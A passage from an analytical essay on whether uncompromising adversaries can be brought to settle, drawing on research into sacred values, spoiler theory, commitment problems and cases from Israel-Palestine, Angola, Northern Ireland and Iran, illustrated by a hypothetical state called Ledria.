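*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports the central experiments. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the analysis opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers called people "moral absolutists" if they also ruled out a trade however great the benefit to their people. By this measure, 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel, 54 percent of the students about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and more than 80 percent of the refugees about the right of return.

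Each person then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. One contained only the painful compromise, one added a material benefit, and one added a symbolic concession by the enemy. The researchers wrote two sets of deals for each group, and the table shows one set for each.

| Who answered | The compromise | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
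| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return and get a state | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel and get a state | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |

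People with only a strong preference reacted as an economist would expect: adding a material benefit to the deal made them less angry and less inclined to support violence against it. Adding one made the absolutists angrier and more disgusted, and raised their support for violent opposition. Among settlers and students, chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in a hundred times, on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In two of the deals the benefit was a life free of war or violence rather than cash, so the absolutists were not only objecting to bribes.

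Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust to 0.518 times the odds under the bare compromise. The ratio was 0.519 for refugees reporting joy at news of a suicide attack and 0.25 for settlers intensely supporting a violent response. If 20 in 100 students would have been intensely angry at the bare compromise, about 11 would be with the apology. On the settlers' measure, 20 in 100 would become about 6. These changes are large, but they are among the angriest people. The evidence that the settlers' average support for violence fell is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.06 even on a one-tailed test.

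The researchers found that symbolic concessions did not seem to make people more confident that either side would carry out the deal. This suggests that the apology did not work as an ordinary costly signal, which would help with a commitment problem by persuading people that the enemy would keep its promises. The concessions also had little practical effect under the deals. For example, the settlers' deal already kept all refugees out of Israel, so giving up the claim to return would not have changed who lived where. In a later review, *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) suggest that the concessions worked by making people feel less humiliated. A Ledrian apology would therefore not replace foreign troops if the hill people also expected betrayal.

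### What the leaders wanted besides an apology

In February and March 2007, Atran asked Israeli and Palestinian leaders about similar trades, working with the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis, a former White House counterterrorism official. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the proposed trade included substantial American aid, he refused more emphatically, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He thought an Israeli apology was important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land.

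When asked, Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said he would seriously consider two states on the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state, but he added conditions. Palestinians would have to change their textbooks to show that they meant it, and the border would have to keep Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. Atran and Axelrod conclude that leaders reacted much as their publics did, except that for leaders a symbolic concession only opened the way to serious bargaining over material things.

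Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, recalls that Hamas leaders were willing to consider *diya*, a customary payment to the victims of a wrong, alongside an apology and the return of a token number of refugees. A payment that would be an insult if it were meant to buy a right can be acceptable as an acknowledgment of injury. Similarly, Israel badly needed money in 1951 but refused to discuss any from West Germany until Germany had publicly expressed contrition.

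Insincere apologies do not work. After American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, offered his "deepest apology" but blamed a few wayward soldiers, and much of the Arab and Muslim world dismissed it. A sincere apology may also be difficult to make because, as Atran and Axelrod point out, showing respect for another people's core values is only feasible when it does not compromise your own. If Ledrian schoolbooks teach that the hill people left the valley freely, a prime minister who apologises for expelling them may find that Ledrians hold the schoolbook account sacred too.

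### Iran's nuclear programme

The Israeli and Palestinian claims are old and partly religious, so Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, looked for the same reaction to a more recent issue. They asked 1,418 Iranians online about a deal to give up nuclear energy, and another 579 about a deal to give up nuclear weapons. In every version, Iran and Israel would both surrender their facilities to the United Nations. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another added the threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

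Fourteen percent of those asked about energy said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. These people approved of the deal less, and expected more public anger, when it came with either the money or the threat. Other respondents' answers barely changed. This was the first evidence that punishments could backfire in the same way as rewards.

Of those asked about weapons, 13 percent gave the same absolute refusal, but neither money nor sanctions made a detectable difference to them. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that nuclear energy mattered more to Iranians' sense of nation and religion than weapons did. That may be right, but only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, too few for a null result to mean much, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. The sample was also highly educated and 83 percent male, and more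 than 40 percent of it lived outside Iran. Still, the result suggests that people who say they would refuse "no matter how great the benefits" may not react to an offer as the theory predicts.

Sheikh and colleagues offer a partial explanation of how new values become sacred. In surveys of 600 young Palestinians between 2006 and 2011, those who prayed and went to mosque more often were more likely to hold the disputed issues sacred, and this link was stronger among those who thought their people were in danger. The study cannot show that danger caused the difference. If it did, Ledria could lead more hill people to hold the valley sacred by threatening to take it for good.

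### Anger as evidence

These experiments suggest testing a refusal with a material offer. Suppose Ledria privately offers the Front a share of the port revenues. If the Front's envoy asks for a bigger share, the Front is probably bargaining. If the offer insults him, and a larger one insults him more, the claim is probably sacred to the people he speaks for.

An angry reply to an offer of money does not show that a settlement is possible, because an irreconcilable Front might react in the same way. A symbolic offer is better for distinguishing an irreconcilable Front from one that might settle. In the table's example, which uses invented figures, Ledria first offers money and gets an angry reply. It then suggests an apology for the expulsions, and the envoy asks to see a draft.

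| | Bargaining | Claim is sacred | Irreconcilable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before either offer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| How often such a Front would be angry at money | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance after the angry reply | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| How often such a Front would ask for a draft | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance after the request | 15% | 64% | 21% |

But the Front can also work this out, and anger is easy to fake. A Front that is only bargaining could pretend to be outraged to get an apology now and the money later. Abu Marzouk's remark about not selling is what either a sincere man or a skilled negotiator would say. An irreconcilable Front can also ask for a draft apology, then publish it as a confession. An angry speech at a rally is much weaker evidence than an angry reply in private, since a leader trapped by his followers would have to make the speech anyway.

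Ledria can make bluffing riskier by setting a deadline. If its offer of port revenues expires at the end of the month and Ledria really will spend the money elsewhere, a bargainer who feigns outrage risks losing something he wants. Refusal is then stronger evidence of sincerity, though a bargainer who doubts the deadline will still bluff.

Sincere anger can also mislead Ledria about whether the Front would compromise. The Front may be reacting to how Ledria phrased the offer. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes experiments in which different wording made the same kind of trade seem less taboo. The Front may also suspect a trick, although Dehghani and colleagues asked their respondents whether the deal was meant to mislead Iranians and found that suspicion did not explain the backfire. To learn the reason for the anger, Ledria would have to ask the envoy,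 who might not tell the truth.

Ginges and colleagues could also show each version of a deal to different people. Ledria has only one Front to deal with, and if it offers money first, the insult may make a later apology less effective. Atran's interviews with leaders had a similar weakness, because each leader heard all the versions and could see what the interviewers were comparing.

### How far the findings travel

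The deals in all of these experiments were hypothetical, so a refugee who told an interviewer that no benefit would be enough gave up nothing by saying so. Some real events do fit the pattern. Atran reports that offering Jewish settlers compensation for leaving Gaza increased their readiness to use violence against their own government. But Israel removed them in 2005 anyway, so the case is better evidence about the settlers' anger than about whether a determined government can get its way.

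The 2011 review by Ginges and colleagues lists cases of the backfire among Indonesian religious students, Muslims in India asked about Kashmir, and Hindus asked about the disputed Babri Mosque, as well as the Iranians. But the same circle of researchers did all of this work, and it would be more convincing if their critics had found the same thing.

Joint polls of Israelis and Palestinians give a more hopeful picture of incentives in general. Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2017) found that a package of them produced majorities for a peace agreement on both sides, and that recognition of each people's national claims was among the most effective incentives. In Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2023), pairs of reciprocal incentives raised support only somewhat. But the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024)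 found that one-sided incentives again produced majorities on both sides in September 2024, after almost a year of war in Gaza. These results cover whole populations, so incentives could still have backfired among absolutists if enough other people moved the other way. That may not matter to a government that needs 51 percent of voters, but it would matter to Ledria if the absolutists had the rockets.

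Sacred values may also be less rigid than the theory implies. Atran lists resistance to social influence among their features, but in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of an al-Qaeda associate became less willing to fight and die for their values after learning that their peers were less willing. The study detected no difference in this effect between sacred and ordinary values, though participants were more outraged at their peers when the value was sacred. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people can still hold a value sacred while becoming less ready to kill for it, which might be enough for Ledria.

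Predicting what leaders will do from public opinion is harder. Atran acknowledges that his framework does not directly model leaders' decisions, and that Hamas leaders who talked to him about peace may have been posturing to relieve Israeli military pressure. He replies that leaders' commitments to sacred values follow popular feeling, and that Hamas has tended to turn to violence after public support for it rose. The Tami Steinmetz Center for Peace Research's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2017) gives him some support, since it found Israeli and Palestinian elites as divided by ideology and party as the public. But leaders who share their followers' feelings must also consider their rivals and their own safety, and none of these surveys measured whether such leaders would sign an agreement.

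### When the enemy's existence is the offence

The experiments mostly concerned claims that people can honour in more than one way. Israel can acknowledge a right of return without admitting millions of refugees, and Palestinians can accept that Jews have a historic tie to Hebron without giving them the city. Atran and Axelrod recommend looking for this kind of ambiguity. The second half of the Front's sentence, about the land returning to the people of the hills, is very ambiguous in the same way. Ledria could return the valley and acknowledge that the hill people once lived in the plain, and the Front's leaders could tell their followers that the land had begun to return.

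The first half, "Ledria shall cease to exist", has much less. Ledria can honour the hill people's dead if that is what they hold sacred, but if they hold Ledria's disappearance sacred, no apology that leaves Ledria standing will satisfy them. The nearest real example in this research is Ramadan Shallah, the leader of Islamic Jihad, who told Atran and Axelrod in 2009, "I will never accept the existence of a state of Israel. Never, ever." When Hamas's political leaders suggested that peace might be possible, the leaders of Islamic Jihad and of Hamas's own armed wing objected.

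The student survey comes closest to testing this, since half of the students supported one of those two movements and one of the deals required them to recognise Israel. Absolutist students were less angry about that deal when Israel apologised, though this does not mean they would have accepted it. The researchers had also identified them as absolutists by their views on Jerusalem and the right of return, so the result does not show how someone who held Israel's destruction itself sacred would react.

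Supporters of a movement may also want less than its charter demands. *What Gazans Want* (Atran and Gomez, 2025) reported that 47 percent of Gazans surveyed in January 2025 preferred the dissolution of Israel. According to Atran, a majority of Gazans that month thought an outcome short of Israel's elimination was the most acceptable and realistic. Ledria could learn from a similar survey in the hill province how many people might follow a leader who settled, but not whether the commander of the rocket units would be one of them.

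## Whether uncompromising adversaries change

A survey of the hill province could show Ledria how many people would refuse a settlement today, but not whether they would still refuse in ten years. Some scholars treat irreconcilability as a permanent trait of a leader or a creed. Others think an actor refuses every offer because it is strong enough to expect victory or too frightened to disarm, and that it will reconsider when its situation changes. If people refuse because of their situation, Ledria may be able to change that situation. Otherwise, it can only contain, defeat or outlast them.

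### Limited, greedy and total spoilers

The best-known version of the trait view comes from the peace processes of the 1990s. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Some stay outside the agreement, while others sign it and then cheat. Stedman sorts them by what they want:

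- A limited spoiler wants something bounded, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers. It may still refuse to bargain over this and make heavy sacrifices for it.
- A greedy spoiler wants more when the costs and risks are low, and less when they are high.
- A total spoiler wants all the power, and its preferences do not change. If it signs a peace, it does so to gain an advantage in the war.

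A total spoiler is roughly an irreconcilable actor in a peace process. Stedman argues that mediators can bring in a limited spoiler by meeting its demands, if the other parties can accept them. With a greedy spoiler, they should set firm limits and use rewards and penalties over a long period. In his view, they must defeat or sideline a total spoiler, because it will use any concession to grow stronger.

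His contrast between two movements shows how hard they can be to tell apart. RENAMO, a guerrilla movement in Mozambique trained by South Africa, massacred civilians and forced children to fight. People called it the "Khmer Rouge of Africa". It signed a peace agreement in October 1992, then boycotted the process for three months. Mediators told the UN envoy, Aldo Ajello, that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for a just cause. So the presidents of neighbouring countries met Dhlakama as a legitimate leader, and Italy gave Ajello $15 million to help turn RENAMO into a political party. Dhlakama kept finding new grievances and tried to boycott the October 1994 election, but Zimbabwe and South Africa warned that they would not accept a boycott. RENAMO ran, lost and took its seats in parliament.

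The Khmer Rouge signed the Cambodian peace accords in 1991 and then refused to disarm. The UN mission tried to address its complaints, but decided that meeting its demands would wreck the agreement, and organised the election without the group. Stedman compares this approach to a train that leaves on time whether or not everyone is aboard. China and Thailand, which had backed the Khmer Rouge, supported the election, and the group never launched a full offensive against the vote. It split in 1996, and the next year some of its soldiers deposed its leader, Pol Pot.

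Anyone who had judged RENAMO by its atrocities would have expected it to behave like its namesake. Stedman says that he classified each group from evidence of its intentions at the time, but he also acknowledges that experienced observers of Mozambique disputed the view that Dhlakama's goals were limited. If RENAMO had gone back to war in 1994, a historian could easily have used the same record to show that it had been a total spoiler all along. (It did take up arms again in 2013, on a much smaller scale, and signed another peace in 2019.)

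"Total" also describes Pol Pot better than it describes his movement. In 1996 Ieng Sary, his brother-in-law and former foreign minister, defected with thousands of fighters in return for a royal pardon. Stedman allows for this, since he thinks a new leader can change a movement's type if the opposition to peace came from the old leader, but not if it came from the followers.

In Rwanda, President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a power-sharing agreement with a mostly Tutsi rebel army in 1993, then delayed carrying it out. Analysts disagreed about whether he was an extremist or was afraid his own followers would kill him. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he complied. This put pressure on Habyarimana but encouraged the Hutu extremists around him, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. In 1994 they launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people. The UN had chosen a threat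 that might work on a reluctant president without asking how it would affect people who wanted the agreement to fail.

### Whether power explains more than type

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major replied to Stedman in 2007 that the balance of power explains the fate of peace agreements better than the type of spoiler does. They argued that many leaders will take as much as they can get, so mediators should ask what a leader could win by going back to war. Much of the evidence for this comes from Stedman's own account. The comparison below is between RENAMO and UNITA, which both lost elections. UNITA was the Angolan rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, and Stedman classifies it as greedy.

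| | UNITA, 1992 | RENAMO, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Forces at the election | A disciplined army, facing a demoralised one | A few thousand troops in reserve, like the government |
| Money for a new war | Diamond mines | Few valuable goods within reach |
| Foreign attitudes | Help from Zaire and parts of South Africa's forces | Neighbours warned against obstruction |
| What it did | Returned to war | Entered parliament |

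An analyst who knew nothing about either man's character could have predicted the fourth row from the first three. But the two men also differed in character. Stedman describes Savimbi as paranoid, megalomaniac and insensitive to losses. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. American officials in Washington thought Savimbi only wanted a better deal and tried to arrange one. Their colleagues in Angola thought he wanted complete power and recommended an ultimatum. About 300,000 Angolans died in the following year.

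Savimbi returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government had rearmed and pushed his forces back and the UN had imposed sanctions. He accepted a new agreement in 1994, but by the end of 1998 the country was at war again. A greedy leader would have behaved this way, and so would a total spoiler who signed agreements in order to recover. Observers can't tell the two apart while the pressure lasts, but this matters less for policy because in both cases the government should have kept up the pressure after he signed.

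Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and six weeks later UNITA's generals signed a ceasefire that lasted. Peace probably became possible both because Savimbi was gone, as Stedman could argue, and because UNITA's army was by then starving and close to defeat, as Greenhill and Major could argue.

Both explanations fit the Upland Front too. It rejected the valley only after a foreign patron's weapons had changed its circumstances and the hardliners' takeover had changed its character. Ledria might therefore get an agreement by persuading the patron to stop sending weapons, even if the hardliners remain in charge.

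*Civil War Termination* (2013) uses a formal model to explain why foreign patrons matter so much. In the model, a government and a rebel group can agree to share power at any time, but each knows that sharing power is a gamble that could leave it either in full control of the government or wiped out. Both may prefer to keep fighting in the hope that the war turns in their favour. Such wars tend to end when the balance of power or one side's tolerance for losses changes sharply, for instance when major foreign support begins or stops. On this account, Ledria's analysts should watch the patron's budget at least as closely as the Front's speeches.

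Marie-Joëlle Zahar, in a chapter of Newman and Richmond's *Challenges to peacebuilding* (2006), argues that violence does not prove a group wants to destroy a peace. In her view, people who have joined a peace process can presumably be kept in it, and will turn to violence only when their reasons for joining disappear. Foday Sankoh, a rebel leader in Sierra Leone, joined on the understanding that he would control the ministry in charge of natural resources, which would let his movement keep trading diamonds. He therefore had reason to stay in the process only while it was profitable.

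Others join an agreement because it gives them a say in government. Lebanon's 1989 accord required two-thirds of the cabinet to approve a new electoral law, but the government adopted one while the Christian opposition's representatives were absent. Most Christian voters then boycotted the 1992 election. Zahar argues that calling the Christian parties spoilers would have been wrong even if they had used force to restore the agreed terms. Newman and Richmond add that outsiders may use the word "spoiler" to serve their own political interests.

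Zahar's starting point excludes some difficult cases, since a total spoiler may have signed only to rearm. Her advice is still practical. If the Front fires on a Ledrian patrol a month after signing a treaty, Ledria's advisor should first check whether Ledria has kept to its own withdrawal timetable.

### Why talks fail between people who want peace

The best-known evidence that fear prevents settlements is Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), which covers 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 percent of civil wars ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 55 percent of international wars. Walter attributed the difference to the commitment problem, while many scholars blamed hatred or irreconcilable goals. The commitment problem is worse in civil wars because the two sides must eventually merge or disband their armies, whereas two countries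 that make peace can keep theirs and go back behind their borders.

Nigeria's war with the breakaway region of Biafra shows how fear of betrayal can look like fanaticism. The government offered the region's Ibo people an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas. The Ibo side refused a ceasefire because it feared a massacre, and the government feared that the other side would use a pause to rearm. An observer who looked only at the generous terms and the refusal might have concluded that no offer would satisfy the Ibo side.

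Walter found that 17 of the 41 wars had serious peace talks. She then asked whether an outside power had guaranteed the safety of the two sides while they carried out the agreement. The guarantee could be a public promise, a few hundred soldiers or a large army.

| | Wars with serious talks | Settlements that lasted five years |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Without one | 11 | 2 |

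If guarantees made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 440. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also fit the theory, because neither side in those wars had a large organised army to give up. Longer wars and military stalemates were also more likely to end in settlements, though the link was weaker. The combatants' goals made no detectable difference. Separatists settled in only one of seven wars, though they might seem easier to satisfy than people who want the whole state.

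Walter also remarks in a footnote that participants in many of these wars insisted they would never compromise and later made major concessions. She suggests they were trying to strengthen their bargaining position. In March 1976 Ian Smith, the prime minister of white-ruled Rhodesia, said he did not believe in black majority rule, "not in a thousand years". Six months later, under pressure from South Africa and the United States, he accepted it in principle. He still wanted whites to control the army and police during the transition, and the rebel leader Robert Mugabe was just as worried about who would command them. Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let Smith have every seat in parliament than the reverse. The rebels signed in 1979, after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Stedman, however, credits the agreement to a change of leader, since Abel Muzorewa had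 replaced Smith by then.

Walter's evidence has several weaknesses. Two of the six guaranteed settlements were in Lebanon, where she counted a massive foreign army as a guarantee if it brought peace, so those cases could hardly have counted against her. She also treats Lebanon's second civil war as settled in 1976, although historians usually date its end to 1990. Even without the Lebanese cases, her result would occur by chance only about once in 90 times. Sudan's 1972 settlement passed her five-year test, but war returned in 1983 after the president broke up the self-governing southern region. This was also a commitment problem, but no transitional guarantee would have solved it.

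Walter also tried to exclude talks in which one side was stalling or pretending. This was reasonable, because she wanted to know why sincere negotiations fail, but it removed most of the irreconcilable actors from the negotiations she counted. Her results are good evidence that fear blocks many deals between people who want one, but they provide little evidence about the 24 wars without serious talks. She accepts that a guarantee cannot end a war the combatants still want to fight.

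### How often armed groups settle

The most quoted figures on terrorist groups come from a study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, which RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008) summarises. They listed 648 groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, with members joining other terrorist groups. The remaining 268 had ended in a way that also ended most of their members' terrorism. Of these, 43 percent ended through politics, 40 percent through police and intelligence work, 10 percent through victory and 7 percent through military force.

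The first figure, 43 percent, is a share of the terrorist groups that ended, so it is not the chance that a terrorist group will settle. The table shows how much the share that settled depends on which groups are counted. The figures for religious groups come from the same data.

| Groups counted | Ended through politics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All that ended, leaving out splintering | 114 of 268 | 43% |
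| All that ended, including splintering | 114 of 404 | 28% |
| All 648 groups | 114 of 648 | 18% |
| Religious groups that ended, leaving out splintering | 3 of 19 | 16% |
| All religious groups | 3 of about 140 | 2% |

"Politics" is also broader than "settlement". It includes the Salvadoran guerrillas who signed a peace agreement in 1992, as well as tiny groups that carried out a few attacks and then went back to peaceful protest. One of these tiny groups bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany in 1995 over the imprisonment of an American journalist. Ledria can learn almost nothing from such a group about a movement with 20,000 fighters and a charter.

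Jones and Libicki also sorted groups by how broad their goals were. From narrowest to broadest, the goals were keeping things as they are, changing a policy, taking territory, replacing a government, building an empire across several states, and remaking society. Most of the groups that ended through politics wanted to change a policy, a border or a government. No group that sought an empire or a social revolution won. RAND concludes that al-Qaeda's goal of a caliphate across the Middle East left little room for a negotiated settlement.

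The chart behind this claim counts how many groups with each goal ended through politics, not what share of them did. If few groups want an empire, few will give up that aim peacefully, however likely each one is to do so. Jones and Libicki also found no correlation between the breadth of a group's goals and how long it lasted.

A group's size was a better guide to how it would end. Police work was quite effective against groups with fewer than 1,000 members, but almost never ended larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, and larger groups were strikingly likely to end by joining the political process. The Front has more than 10,000 members, so the overall figure of 43 percent would be a poor starting point for Ledria even if the Front's end were certain.

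### Religious claims

Religious groups were much harder to end, though none achieved victory. Only 32 percent had ended by 2006, compared with 62 percent of all groups. They were newer on average, but they also outlasted other groups that started in the same decade.

Isak Svensson, a Swedish political scientist, studied armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003 and found that a settlement was less likely when the government or the rebels made explicitly religious demands, but not when the two sides merely belonged to different religions. In 2021, Desirée Nilsson and Svensson found that civil wars involving Islamist rebels were also more likely to start again after stopping.

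These reasons justify lowering an estimate, but not to zero. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines fought for an independent Islamic state, then dropped the demand for independence and signed an agreement in 2014 for a self-governing Muslim region. In Tajikistan, an opposition that included an Islamist party ended a civil war in 1997 in return for a share of government posts. The party kept to politics, but the government banned it as a terrorist organisation in 2015. Islamist leaders elsewhere may conclude from this that trusting a government is dangerous.

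### Groups that change before anyone counts them

A researcher who records only one aim for each movement can underestimate how often absolutist movements make peace. Suppose 100 movements begin by vowing to destroy a neighbour. Over 25 years, 30 of them drop the vow, and 20 of those make peace. Of the 70 that keep it, only two make peace. If the researcher classifies each movement by its aim at the end, the peace rate for absolutist movements is 2 out of 70, or 3 percent. But a government facing one of these movements at the beginning does not know whether it will drop the vow. The chance of peace at that point is 22 percent, because 22 of the original 100 movements eventually make peace.

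That figure covers 25 years, or about 1 percent a year if spread evenly, so a prime minister who wants a treaty before the next election should still expect to fail. The same history can make it wrong to conclude that an adversary will never settle, even if it probably will not settle this year.

Other choices about whom to count raise the estimate. Mediators are more likely to attempt talks, and foreign governments are more likely to send troops, when success already seems possible. The wars with guarantees may therefore have been easier to settle, and Ledria could not expect the same success by sending peacekeepers to a movement that had never shown any interest in peace.

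The analyst also has to decide which cases the adversary resembles. Jones and Libicki classified Hamas as mainly nationalist because they thought its fundamental objective was to liberate Palestine. An analyst who classified it as religious would, from the same facts, start with a much lower estimate of the chance of a political ending. Fearon (2017) points out that civil wars in the Middle East and North Africa affect the major powers more directly than those in Asia, Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. If those powers take opposite sides, they may be unable to agree on a peacekeeping force. Settlement rates from places where the UN could send one would then overstate the chance of a settlement.

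No comparison class is correct for every purpose. An advisor can try two or three sensible ones, such as large territorial movements and movements with religious demands, and tell the minister how far apart the estimates are. If they range from 5 to 40 percent, reporting only 22 percent would hide how little the advisor knows.

### The PLO, the IRA and the Islamic State

The Palestine Liberation Organization's 1968 charter called armed struggle the only way to liberate Palestine and declared the founding of Israel illegal. In 1974 the PLO said it would set up an authority on any territory it could liberate, which many Israelis took as a plan to conquer the country in stages. The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, accepted Israel's right to exist in 1988 and formally recognised Israel in 1993. The Palestinian parliament-in-exile did not vote to amend the charter until 1996, three years after the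 Oslo agreement.

Arafat led the PLO throughout, so a new leader cannot explain the change. Circumstances seem to explain it. Israel had driven the PLO out of Lebanon in 1982, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Gulf states had cut off funding after Arafat sided with Iraq in 1990. People still dispute whether Arafat had given up the aim or only the method, especially since the peace process collapsed into a new uprising in 2000.

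The Irish Republican Army fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite the island, and it settled without giving up that aim. The 1998 agreement left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom until a majority there votes to leave, which let republicans pursue the same goal through elections. The IRA had broken an earlier ceasefire in 1996, after the British government demanded that it begin disarming before talks, and it did not finish disarming until 2005. Some members never accepted the settlement, and a breakaway group killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh four months after the agreement. Compromise was easier for the IRA than it would be for the Front, because the IRA did not want to abolish Britain.

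The Islamic State is the best modern candidate for an irreconcilable actor. It declared a caliphate in 2014, rejected the legitimacy of every existing state and treated peace with them as a religious offence. It lost its last territory in Syria in 2019, and several of its leaders have died since, but neither defeat nor new leadership has led it to seek a settlement. Its history supports the view of Krasner and Eikenberry (2018), in *Conclusion*, that irreconcilable groups often require military victory or partition. Even so, its fighters made local bargains, including one in 2017 that let hundreds of them leave the Syrian city of Raqqa. No government offered it a political settlement, so its refusal was never properly tested, though its ideology gave governments little reason to try.

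Ahmed al-Sharaa, a rival with the same origins, took a different course. He founded al-Qaeda's Syrian branch with help from the man who later led the Islamic State, but broke with that man in 2013 and with al-Qaeda in 2016. He turned to governing a province, overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, and visited the White House less than a year later. An analyst in 2012 who judged both men by their creed would have given them about the same chance of dealing with Washington. Al-Sharaa changed while he was gaining power, so weakness isn't the only thing that moderates a movement. The need to feed a province and satisfy Turkey, a powerful neighbour, may have mattered more.

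### Iran

Iran's leaders have led chants of "Death to America" and "Death to Israel" since the revolution of 1979. They have also given up an uncompromising aim at least once. During the war with Iraq, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the revolution's founder, insisted on fighting until Saddam Hussein fell. In July 1988, with Iran's army in retreat and its economy exhausted, Khomeini accepted a ceasefire that left Saddam in power. He still hated Saddam as much as before, and he compared the decision to drinking poison.

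In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted close inspection. It could continue to enrich uranium at a low level. Some Iranians had told researchers that no benefit could justify a complete halt, and the deal did not require one. Two months later Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, said that Israel would not exist in 25 years.

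Supporters of the Iran nuclear deal saw a hostile government accepting a bargain that served its interests. Critics answered that Iran had given up nothing permanent, since the main limits would expire, and that it kept building missiles and arming groups such as Hezbollah. These claims can both be true, because the agreement did not cover Israel's existence, Iran's missiles or its allies, so Iran could keep every promise in it while remaining hostile.

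International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, arguing that it was too weak. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The enrichment fits two explanations. Those who trust Iran least say it proves that Iran had always wanted nuclear weapons, while others say Iran was trying to regain leverage after the United States had broken its promise.

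Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in 2024. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear and military sites two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States joined the attack. Israeli leaders argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb for them to wait. The United States fought a much larger campaign in 2026, Operation Epic Fury. Even if the Israelis were right, an Iranian official who had opposed the 2015 deal could now say that neither signing an agreement nor negotiating a new one had protected the country. Any future offer has to overcome that argument, and more sanctions relief would not be enough on its own.

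The chants do little to help decide among these views, because crowds chanted them both in the year Iran signed the agreement and in the years it went to war. The nuclear record is better evidence, but only about whether Iran would make and keep a limited bargain with governments it called enemies. Iran did so, keeping to the nuclear terms while those governments kept to theirs. It might have done this because it wanted only security, or because it feared a war while still hoping to see Israel destroyed. The main limits on enrichment would have lasted until about 2030, and Iran's behaviour after that would have helped to show which was true.

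## How well leaders and intelligence agencies have read intentions

Some adversaries give up uncompromising aims, but their opponents can take advantage of the change only if they notice it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines what leaders and intelligence agencies look at when they judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration's view of Mikhail Gorbachev.

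She tested three theories. The capabilities thesis holds that people infer intentions from military strength, so an adversary that is arming quickly looks hostile. The behaviour thesis holds that they watch other actions that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms treaty. If a government signs a treaty to scrap missiles, observers should change their minds at the signing if the behaviour thesis is right, but only once the missiles are gone if the capabilities thesis is right.

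Yarhi-Milo's own theory, selective attention, is that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different evidence. Leaders favour evidence that fits what they already believe. They also favour vivid evidence, such as a face-to-face meeting, even if the other side gave up nothing to provide it. Intelligence agencies favour the evidence they are best at collecting, which is usually about weapons. This theory fitted all three cases better than the competing theories.

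### Personal impressions and missile counts

In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali army. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had entered office more distrustful of Moscow than his colleagues, saw the intervention as part of a larger Soviet plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting "targets of opportunity". The intervention was costly, but it did not settle their disagreement about Soviet intentions, because each man interpreted it in line with what he already believed.

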